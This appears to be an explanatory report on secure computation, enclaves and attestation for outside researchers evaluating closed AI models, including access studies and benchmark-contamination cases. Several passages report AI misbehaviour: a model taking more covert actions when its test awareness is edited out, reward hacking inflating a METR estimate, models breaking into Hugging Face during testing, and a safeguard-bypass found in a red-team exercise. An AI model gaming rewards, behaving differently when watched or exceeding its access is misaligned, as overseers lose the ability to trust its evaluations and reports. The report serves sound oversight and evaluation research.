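# Secure computation and privacy-enhancing technology for outside research on closed AI models

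## The confidentiality problem and the basic terms

Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods for computing on information that its holder will not share. Most come from cryptography, and the usual examples used to be votes, medical records and bank balances. A newer use is studying closed AI models, which outsiders can query but not copy. An outsider sends text through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet) and gets text back. All the processing happens on machines that the developer controls or rents.

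The model owner is the organisation that holds the model. The evaluator is an outside person or body that tests or studies it, such as a university group, a government institute or a nonprofit that publishes scores. The problem is awkward because evaluators often have secrets too. If only one side had something to hide, the other could solve the problem by handing over its material.

### What each side keeps secret

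A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has software to run them has the model. The owner cannot take it back. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that owners keep weights secret because of the capital invested in them, their value as intellectual property, and the harm people could do with a capable model. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that an owner who publishes weights also gives up any technical means of stopping dangerous uses.

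Inference code is the software that loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer. Owners treat much of it as a trade secret because it reveals the model's architecture and the engineering that makes a large model cheap to run.

Two other quantities exist only while the model is running. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes as the model turns a prompt into an answer. Logits are the final raw scores, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, the model's probability for it as the next token is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. Researchers who study model internals want both, but owners mostly withhold them because they can reveal more about the weights than finished text does.

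Usage logs record what people typed and what the model answered. They contain medical worries, company code and other things users did not mean to publish, so privacy is the obvious reason to restrict access to them. One reason to keep the logs is that, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags one. A tamper-proof log records each access.

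The evaluator's main secret is the private benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for grading the answers, and it is private if its author does not publish the questions. Some questions are sensitive in themselves, such as those that try to draw out instructions for weapons. The more general worry is benchmark contamination, which *FictionalQA* (2025) defines as test samples, or other information about the test, leaking into training and inflating the score.

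Contamination can be severe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are models trained on text but not yet tuned into assistants. The study gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing past its answer, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one. When the study marked every leaked item across 20 benchmarks as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

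That scoring rule is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. The benchmarks were also mostly public, so a developer could scrape them from the web unintentionally. The figures therefore show what happens to a score once questions get into training, but they aren't evidence that questions sent through an API end up there. Evaluators worry about the API route because they would have no way of seeing it happen.

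### The bind, in one case

In June 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had begun requiring users to let it keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want Anthropic to store its unpublished puzzles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the foundation offered to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

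This problem doesn't arise when a model's weights are public, because the evaluator can download them and run the test on its own computers. Anthropic could in principle have sent the foundation a copy of Fable 5. But Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards and only to approved partners. The classifiers that screen prompts for dangerous requests are separate from the model, so a copy of the weights would not have included them. Even an evaluator with good intentions can also be hacked. Trask and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* that, to the best of their knowledge, no external evaluator has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

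The usual solution is a contract in which the model's owner promises zero data retention (also called zero logging), meaning that it will answer the prompts but store neither the prompts nor the answers. ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every model provider it tests. It acknowledges in its testing policy that sending tasks to outside APIs may still leak some of them over time, so it calls the set of tasks it sends "Semi-Private". In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, this set has 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a separate private set, also of 120 tasks, as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

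An evaluator with a zero-logging contract still has to trust that the owner's systems do what the owner believes they do. The questions still arrive on the owner's servers in plain text. Even an honest company can have a debugging tool that writes requests to disk, or a training pipeline that picks up a folder by mistake, and the evaluator can inspect neither. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the continuation test that exposed ERNIE needed a base model and control over when the model stops writing, and commercial APIs commonly offer only the finished assistant.

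The promise can also change. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic's June rule overrode zero-retention agreements already negotiated with customers, with no opt-out. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes that option and also offers eligible customers zero retention for a limited time, for their own internal business applications, though Anthropic can modify or withdraw the arrangement. It isn't obvious that a published benchmark run would count as an internal business application. Both options also concern only storage, so the model still has to read the prompt on machines outside the evaluator's control.

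The foundation's refusal did not last. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, with a score of 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The June episode is still a useful test case because both sides had a reasonable position, and a better contract would not have fully satisfied both.

### Structured transparency and its five guarantees

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces rules, set beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. The paper's everyday example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a suitcase is safe without anyone seeing its contents. For an evaluator and a model owner, the rule might be that both learn the score and nobody learns anything else.

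They trace the difficulty of enforcing such rules to three problems, all of which appear in the ARC case. The copy problem is that whoever receives information, whether puzzles or weights, can do as they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact is often hard to share without revealing others. A barman who checks a driver's licence needs only the age but also sees the address, and a score is hard to believe without seeing the questions and answers behind it. A trusted third party eases both problems but creates a third, the recursive oversight problem, because the third party now knows more than either side did and somebody has to oversee it.

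Trask and colleagues divide the goal into five guarantees, which Bluemke and colleagues later applied to outside scrutiny of AI models in general. The June dispute shows what each guarantee would have had to provide.

Input privacy means that a party can process information without being able to read it. Anthropic's machines would have worked through the puzzles without Anthropic seeing them, and the foundation would have used the weights without getting a copy. The tools are trusted execution environments, or enclaves (areas of a chip's memory that the hardware encrypts against the machine's own operator), and cryptographic methods. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that homomorphic encryption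 needs heavy computation even for simple jobs, while multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages. But if Anthropic cannot read the prompts, it cannot search them for misuse unless its classifiers also run inside the protected environment.

Output privacy means that whoever receives the result, here the score, should not be able to use it to work out the puzzles or the weights. The best-known tool is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the released results. It suits statistics about many people, such as figures drawn from usage logs. For a benchmark run, an output check is more natural, in which a person or a program reviews the result before it is released.

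The third guarantee, input verification, is proof that the inputs are what they are claimed to be. This was a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic's apps silently passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log event. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found the older model answering on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement about secret data is true and reveal nothing more) are tools for input verification. An owner could use them to prove which version of a model the evaluator had tested.

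Output verification is proof that the computation ran as agreed. The foundation would want to know that its own test software ran unedited on every puzzle and produced the final number. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which software an enclave loaded, provides much of this proof, and zero-knowledge proofs can in principle provide more. Open University's teaching page *Structured Transparency* describes output verification as harder than input verification and still under development.

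The last one, flow governance, determines who can change the arrangement. The teaching page compares it to a safe with a lock for every interested party, so that nobody can change the terms alone. Flow governance would block moves like Anthropic's change to its retention rule, which overrode signed agreements. Contracts and escrow are the older ways to provide it. Multi-party computation can also provide it if the parties split control so that nothing runs without all of them, as can software that runs code only after both sides have approved it.

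Not every case needs all five. For example, output privacy is unnecessary when the person who receives the output also supplied the only input. No single tool covers everything, either. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* says that combining tools can make up for their individual limits, but that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use is still hard. Proof is also in tension with secrecy, because the simplest way to convince a doubter is to show the data.

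### Seeing the inputs and learning from the result

Input privacy concerns who can see the inputs during the computation, while output privacy concerns what the result reveals to the person who receives it. People often confuse these first two guarantees, but a system can provide one perfectly and fail completely to provide the other.

If an owner places its weights in a flawless enclave and lets an evaluator run any program there, the evaluator can submit one that writes the weights to the results file. The evaluator then has a copy of the model, even though the encryption held and no operator saw anything. An ordinary API test has the opposite problem. Readers learn almost nothing about the questions from a published score of 30%, but the owner's machines have processed every question in plain text.

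Even a small result reveals something about the private data behind it. In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. A protocol can give them the answer while keeping both balances hidden. But if the one with $5 million learns that the other is richer, she knows that the other has more than $5 million. No protocol can prevent this, because it follows from the answer they agreed to share.

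Repeated queries can reveal individual results even when each query returns only a total. Suppose a model gets 41 of 100 questions right, and 40 of 99 when the evaluator leaves out question 17. If its other answers stayed the same, it got question 17 right. This hardly matters for a benchmark, but if the hundred items are people in a usage log, the same subtraction exposes one person's record.

### What an intermediary can do

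An intermediary is a third party between the model's owner and the evaluator. The term covers several jobs, and some let the intermediary learn much more than others.

The host operates the machine that runs the model on the benchmark questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions, among the remedies for contamination, keeping the benchmark private and having a trusted third party perform the evaluation. Without encryption, such a host may see both the model and the questions, which is a clear case of the recursive oversight problem. An enclave is meant to let the host run the evaluation without seeing either.

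A code reviewer reads the programs before they run and looks for anything that would send data out. ARC Prize does this when people submit open-source systems for verification, checking that the code does not log sensitive information or call unknown APIs. The reviewer does not need to see the data but does see the code, which is a problem if the code is a trade secret. An output checker reads the results before release.

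The party that verifies attestations learns the least. It compares the signed hardware report with the fingerprint of the software that everyone agreed to run, without needing to see the evaluation questions or the model's weights. Trask and colleagues want each participant in a double-blind evaluation to be able to make this comparison alone. If the software is open and always builds to an identical file, a participant can rebuild it to get the expected fingerprint, or have a trusted auditor do so.

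One organisation may do more than one of these jobs. In the 2026 pilot described in *Double Blind Evals*, Google owned the Gemini model under test, supplied the cloud that ran the enclave, and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation report. The paper concedes that this last arrangement requires the evaluator to place more trust in Google.

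## What outside researchers need, according to surveys and access studies

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the minimum access an outsider needs to do useful safety research. They gathered the safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published since 2020, and added papers that cited them. For each of the 66 papers, they recorded what the researchers had done to their models. They also interviewed 12 researchers from a range of fields, employers and levels of seniority.

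They sorted access into five kinds. Sampling means sending prompts and collecting answers, possibly with the logits. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen data. Inspecting means reading internal values such as weights and activations, and modifying means changing them while the model runs. The fifth kind, "meta", covers training data, snapshots from earlier in training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built the model.

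Researchers' access to models depended heavily on where they worked. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied the company's own models. Only one of the 18 academic papers relied on that kind of access, while ten used openly published models and five used an API. The 15 papers on evaluation mostly needed only sampling. About three-quarters of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) involved fine-tuning a model, and none of the 19 used an API. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, needed the most access, and one interviewee said that for such work "you'd need everything".

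Interviewees also reported abandoned projects, which do not appear in the literature. Seven interviewees, all academics, said they chose projects largely according to the access available. Eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the models. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then heard after publication that the model had never had such training.

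*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviews evaluation techniques instead of surveying researchers. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so she mostly finds the problems she thought to look for. She also can't test the safety filters separately from the model behind them. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access removes these limits by exposing all of the model's internals, and grey-box access exposes some of them.

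The most useful idea for secure computation in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" is "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. According to the paper, this permits every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning that full white-box access does. The condition is hard to enforce because an auditor's program could, for example, write the weights to its results file.

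*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits work on any architecture, are easy to repeat, and reflect how the system behaves in practice.

The last of those claims holds less well now, because models sometimes recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access doesn't let researchers edit the chain of thought.

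Two later papers tried to standardise the vocabulary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It defines three levels, AL1 to AL3, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and treats time as a separate need. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes from a Google-supported project at the British defence institute RUSI, which held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all. It adopts the three levels and adds tools, network connections and computing infrastructure, though its main subject is security risk.

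Researchers still define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also list the raw chain of thought under black-box access, but Hurel and colleagues place it one level higher. An evaluator negotiating with a model's owner would therefore do better to name the operations she needs than to rely on a label.

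### Eight research needs and their technical demands

The access studies mostly list operations and give little detail about the computing those operations require, which the designer of a secure system has to plan for. Most of the demands in this table follow from how the operations work.

| Research need | Operations | Researcher's involvement | Output | Machines | Network | Can the researcher specify it in advance? |
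| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-prompt benchmark | Sample answers and grade them | None during the run | A score, plus some answers to check | Enough to run the model | None | Yes |
| Sampling with logits | Read token scores, change the sampling method | Low | Huge if raw, small if summarised | Same | None | Mostly |
| Reading and changing activations | Read or overwrite internal values mid-run | High | Huge if raw, small if summarised | Same, with modified inference code | None | Rarely |
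| Fine-tuning | Train on new data, sometimes with a custom objective | Between runs | The tuned model's answers | Several times as much memory | Usually none | Each run, but not the series |
| Comparing checkpoints | Run one test on several versions | Low | One set of results per version | Same, reused or multiplied | None | Yes |
| Training-data queries | Search, count or sample documents | Moderate | Yes or no, counts, extracts | Large storage, ordinary processors | None | Searches yes, browsing no |
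| Log analysis | Classify and count conversations | Moderate | Totals and trends | Storage, often a classifier model | None | Partly |
| Agent evaluation | Long runs with tools and code execution | Between runs, then heavy review | Very long transcripts | The model plus separate task machines | Simulated or restricted | Tasks yes, review no |

A fixed-prompt benchmark is the easiest case, but even then a score alone isn't enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) tells evaluators to review samples from every assessment. The model may have refused a question it could answer, or the question may be flawed. A secure system therefore has to let someone read at least some of the answers.

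Logits greatly increase the amount of data to review. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each logit takes two bytes, each position in the text produces 200 kilobytes of logits, and a 1,000-token answer produces 200 megabytes. Ten thousand such answers produce two terabytes of logits, which is too much for a reviewer to check by eye, compared with roughly 40 megabytes of text. But many studies need only the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which is a few bytes per question. A program inside the secure environment could calculate that probability and discard the logits.

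Saving one set of 10,000 activations from each layer of a 100-layer model produces about two megabytes per token, but researchers often want to know only whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the model has classified its input as a test. To find out, they train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations. She may also learn something from an ablation, which sets part of the model to zero to see what changes, without knowing the original values.

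Their interviewees disagreed about how much such a system could hide. One thought a researcher could map some well-understood structures inside a model without seeing the exact numbers. Another said the system would necessarily reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and size of its components. Both may be right, since a researcher who can't see the weights could still learn that an effect appeared in layer 43.

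Fine-tuning needs more memory because training has to store gradients (the calculated directions in which to adjust each weight) and other working values along with the weights. With a custom objective, the researcher's own code also controls part of the training. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed, which worries the model's owner but is why evaluators want it. The tuned copy therefore needs at least as much protection as the original.

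Comparing two checkpoints takes less computing than proving which checkpoints they are. Without that proof, the owner could supply the same checkpoint twice, and the evaluator may conclude that training changed nothing. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists older models among the things researchers need and notes that developers often withdraw them. A secure system can record which version it ran, but the owner still has to keep the old files.

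Training data and logs are collections of documents, so researchers' questions about them are closer to database queries. Bucknall and Trager suggest letting researchers check a limited number of times whether a given string appears in a training set. For logs, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the example of checking whether a chatbot produces toxic responses in real use. Researchers can do both without a copy of the records, but releasing totals repeatedly can still expose individual users, so published chatbot logs need their own protections.

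### Agent evaluations

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Testing one requires a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of what has happened and retries failed actions. OpenAI warns that the harness can determine whether an ability shows up. For example, GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when the harness condenses earlier events so that they still fit in the model's context.

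A secure environment that supports only a stripped-down harness could therefore lead researchers to underestimate a dangerous model. A small token budget could do the same. In a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. Slow encrypted hardware would be a problem for tests this long, though not for a hundred exam questions.

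The transcripts are a bigger problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. A system that released only the first estimate would have protected privacy but reported about twice the corrected figure.

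So someone has to read the transcripts, or at least a good sample of them. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read a hundred million tokens, which is roughly 75 million words. Much of a token budget may go on text that the model rereads, but even a tenth of those words would take 500 hours. The transcripts also contain both parties' secrets, because they include the evaluator's tasks and the model's chain of thought, which owners often keep private. It therefore isn't obvious who should read them in a double-blind test.

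Hurel and colleagues list code execution, outside connections and login credentials among the things evaluators may need. A secure environment is much easier to defend without an internet connection, and many tasks can use a simulated one, but the simulation can be unrealistic enough for the model to notice. A real connection has risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that this happened during safety testing. Containing an agent requires controls beyond the enclave itself, which is designed to keep the operator out.

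### Exploratory research and pre-approved code

Beers and Toner describe a basic workflow for studying a closed system. The researcher proposes a question and the code to answer it, the owner approves them, the code runs, and the researcher receives the answer. This workflow suits benchmarks well. Fixing the method beforehand also prevents the researcher from changing the test until it gives a striking result.

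In exploratory work, researchers refine their question as they go. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gives dishonest answers to certain prompts. She compares activations on honest and dishonest answers and finds a difference in the middle layers. She then suppresses it, sees the model refuse everything, and realises that she has found something to do with refusal. So she changes the prompts and runs a third experiment, which she could not have designed before seeing the result of the second.

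If each approval takes one working day, a researcher who needs forty in sequence waits eight weeks. She can catch bugs by running her code on a mock asset before she submits it, but this won't help her choose the next experiment, because a fake model with random weights has no dishonest behaviour to find.

Pre-approval also reveals to the owner what the researcher suspects. Beers and Toner describe deployments in which the owner could refuse any question, and they suggest legislation to make owners comply with important research. Such a law could limit refusals but wouldn't make the steps any faster. One alternative is to approve a set of operations and let the researcher combine them freely during a session, as some remote interpretability systems do. The reviewer then has to think about every combination, which is harder than reading one script.

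### What outsiders get in 2026 without these technologies

Most outside testers get API access and a short deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that access depends on the developer's discretion and lists practical obstacles, including very low rate limits, updates during a test, and overloaded providers that switch to a weaker model without notice. Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks and that several testers often share one rate-limited connection.

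The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access takes more time to use, so an evaluator who receives activations but has to report within days will probably run her existing tests.

A few organisations get better access. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had reasoning traces where they needed them since GPT-5. In the comments under *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, one person wrote that METR had publicly reported testing GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and another wrote that Apollo had no version of Claude Fable without the classifiers that restrict AI research. Forum comments are weak evidence, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the level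 and type of access.

Government institutes have the best-established relationships with developers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart tests models before release under voluntary agreements. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious requests, and AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all of them. In these accounts, institutes get early access, large token budgets and cooperation from the developer, which is much more than a university gets. None of the accounts describes an institute running the weights on its own machines.

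Developers also run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, and found that developers had done 68% of them internally.

Embedded evaluators are the main non-technical alternative. They come from an outside organisation but work within the company, so the model weights don't have to leave it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

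Embedding evaluators in the company could work better for exploratory research than any system of pre-approved code, because an evaluator could follow up a strange result the same afternoon and ask the engineer who trained the model about it. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use: confidentiality agreements, personnel screening, temporary accounts and records of every file opened.

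The arrangement is much weaker at protecting the evaluator's secrets, because a private benchmark run on the company's computers is exposed in the same way as one sent through an API. The arrangement also scales poorly, since a company might accommodate ten embedded evaluators but is unlikely to accommodate a thousand graduate students. And the public has to trust that people who depend on the company for access will report what they find. An enclave could hide the benchmark even from the company, while the embedded evaluator did the work that needs judgement.

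### What stated needs can and cannot show

The access studies are good evidence of the obstacles researchers face. When seven academics say that access determined their choice of projects, there is little reason to doubt them. The studies are weaker evidence about which kinds of access would lead to discoveries, because nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have found.

Counting the methods in published papers similarly doesn't show why researchers used them. Evaluation researchers in 2023 may have relied on sampling because it was enough, or because APIs offered little else. The counts also go out of date. In 2023 interviewees said that interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, but by 2026 Anthropic was using probes on Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research reports that the probes and related tools found unspoken signs of the model recognising a test at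 a rate of 6.5%, while its written reasoning showed such signs at a rate of 0.8%.

Many of the people who say what outside researchers need have a stake in the answer. Deeper access makes Apollo's work easier, and three people who worked there co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues. Developers have the opposite incentive, since every extra form of access takes staff time and adds risk. These incentives don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to prefer experiments to testimony.

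The best experiments so far are on test awareness, where deeper access clearly changed the result. But developers ran or helped run them, with knowledge and time that outsiders wouldn't have. The 6.5% figure also depends on the tools having interpreted the activations correctly. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards with prompts, which suggests that shallow access can still reveal a lot when skilled people have enough time and a large budget.

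*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats which forms of access suit which research methods as an open question. One way to study it would be to plant a known flaw in a model and give similar teams different kinds of access to the model. If one team worked through an enclave or pre-approved code, the trial would also show how many findings researchers miss because of the protection.

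## Trusted execution environments and what attestation proves

Customers who rent a computer in a data centre normally have to trust the company that runs it. The company's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, and they can use it to read a customer's data in memory. They could also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back made-up results. Chip makers designed enclaves and attestation to prevent both.

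Early enclaves protected a single program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that they had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Ordinary software runs in one with few changes, so a model owner can largely keep its existing inference code. But this enlarges the trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold), which now includes an operating system.

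### From the chip to the release of data

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip also generates a new key for encrypting memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, where the computation happens, and the chip encrypts it before sending it to the memory modules. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext but can still see which parts of memory the program uses and when. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk.

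Next comes measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. In a common scheme, the chip combines these hashes in a register. If *R*ᵢ is the register's value after layer *L*ᵢ has loaded, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, then

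*R*ᵢ = H(*R*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*L*ᵢ)).

The final value depends on every layer and on their order. If an operator swaps a layer, every hash value computed from that point on changes, and software that loads later can't restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, a nonce, and a temporary public key that the enclave generates at startup. The nonce is a random number that the outsider has just chosen. Without it, the operator could record a report from an enclave running the expected software, change the software, and keep sending the old report. The key protects the outsider's data if the operator shows her a genuine report from one machine but connects her to another, because only the enclave that generated the key can read what she encrypts with it.

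Before sending data to an enclave, a user checks the manufacturer's certificates, the nonce, the chip's firmware version and the measurements, and proceeds only if everything matches. A model's weights are so large that their owner may store them encrypted in the cloud and release only the decryption key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how the enclave gets this key. The enclave sends its report to a key management service, which checks the report, encrypts the key with the enclave's temporary public key, and sends it back.

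The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps the key to her test questions in the model owner's cloud gives the owner a way to read them, however good the enclave is. The key service must also reject enclaves in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program run. It must reject old enclave software with known flaws too, since a retired version may still have a genuine signature.

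### Bringing in the GPU

Large language models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory. Data reaches a GPU over PCIe, a connection that an attacker with access to the machine could tap. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) investigated how NVIDIA's H100 GPU joins a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes only overviews, so the researchers intercepted the communication between NVIDIA's software and the chip and compared it with the company's patents.

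Like the processor, the H100 has a secret key burned into it. At startup, a small security processor on the GPU checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that protect their later traffic. The GPU produces its own signed attestation report. An evaluator needs to check this report as well as the processor's, because a well-protected processor could otherwise send her questions to a GPU with its protection switched off.

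The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory outside the enclave. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it. Someone watching the buffer or the PCIe connection sees only ciphertext, but the plain data exists in both the processor's enclave and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the processor just forwards the data and only the GPU can decrypt it, so the software on the processor would not need its own enclave.

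According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Reading the memory would require opening the chip's package and probing it, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. The lack of NVLink encryption matters more for evaluations, because many frontier models are too large for one GPU and their activations must travel between several. The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both, though the study had no confidential Blackwell machine to test. Asad and Grunseid later ran models with up to 397 billion weights on eight Blackwell GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but they assumed the security worked and measured only speed.

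### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the enclave loaded a particular file, but the evaluator also has to know what the file does. If the hash came from the owner, a match shows only that the enclave loaded the owner's software.

The evaluator also has to connect the published source code to the hash. Compiling the same source on two computers often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same hash. The evaluator can then read the code, compile it, and compare hashes to confirm that the enclave loaded what she read. Trask and colleagues note in *Double Blind Evals* that everyone who honestly rebuilds the code gets the same result, so a single person who publishes a different one can expose a substitution.

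Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain why one party can't build the software for everyone. If the model owner builds it, the others can't rule out that the owner added a function to copy their data. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including compiling the software and packaging it for the enclave. Where this isn't possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on a version that an outside group has built and checked.

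In the 2026 Gemini pilot, the evaluators used Confidential Space, Google's enclave service. Google publishes the operating system's source code and its expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so nobody outside Google can reproduce a build to check the result. The evaluators had to trust the build process instead.

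Settings can cause trouble even when the build is perfect. Gloria Z cites Trail of Bits' security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which stressed the danger of leaving settings such as environment variables and feature flags out of the measurement. If an unmeasured setting turns on request logging, the hash will still match while the machine logs every test question. The program can also have ordinary bugs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* by describing trusted computers as guaranteeing the behaviour of a "correctly constructed" program.

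Only the chip maker can rebuild a processor's microcode, which translates instructions into the chip's internal operations, or the firmware of its secure processor. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to take these on trust, and note that users already trust the same company to sign the attestation. They also argue that the risk is limited. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware can't be passed off as up to date. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't target one customer with a special version.

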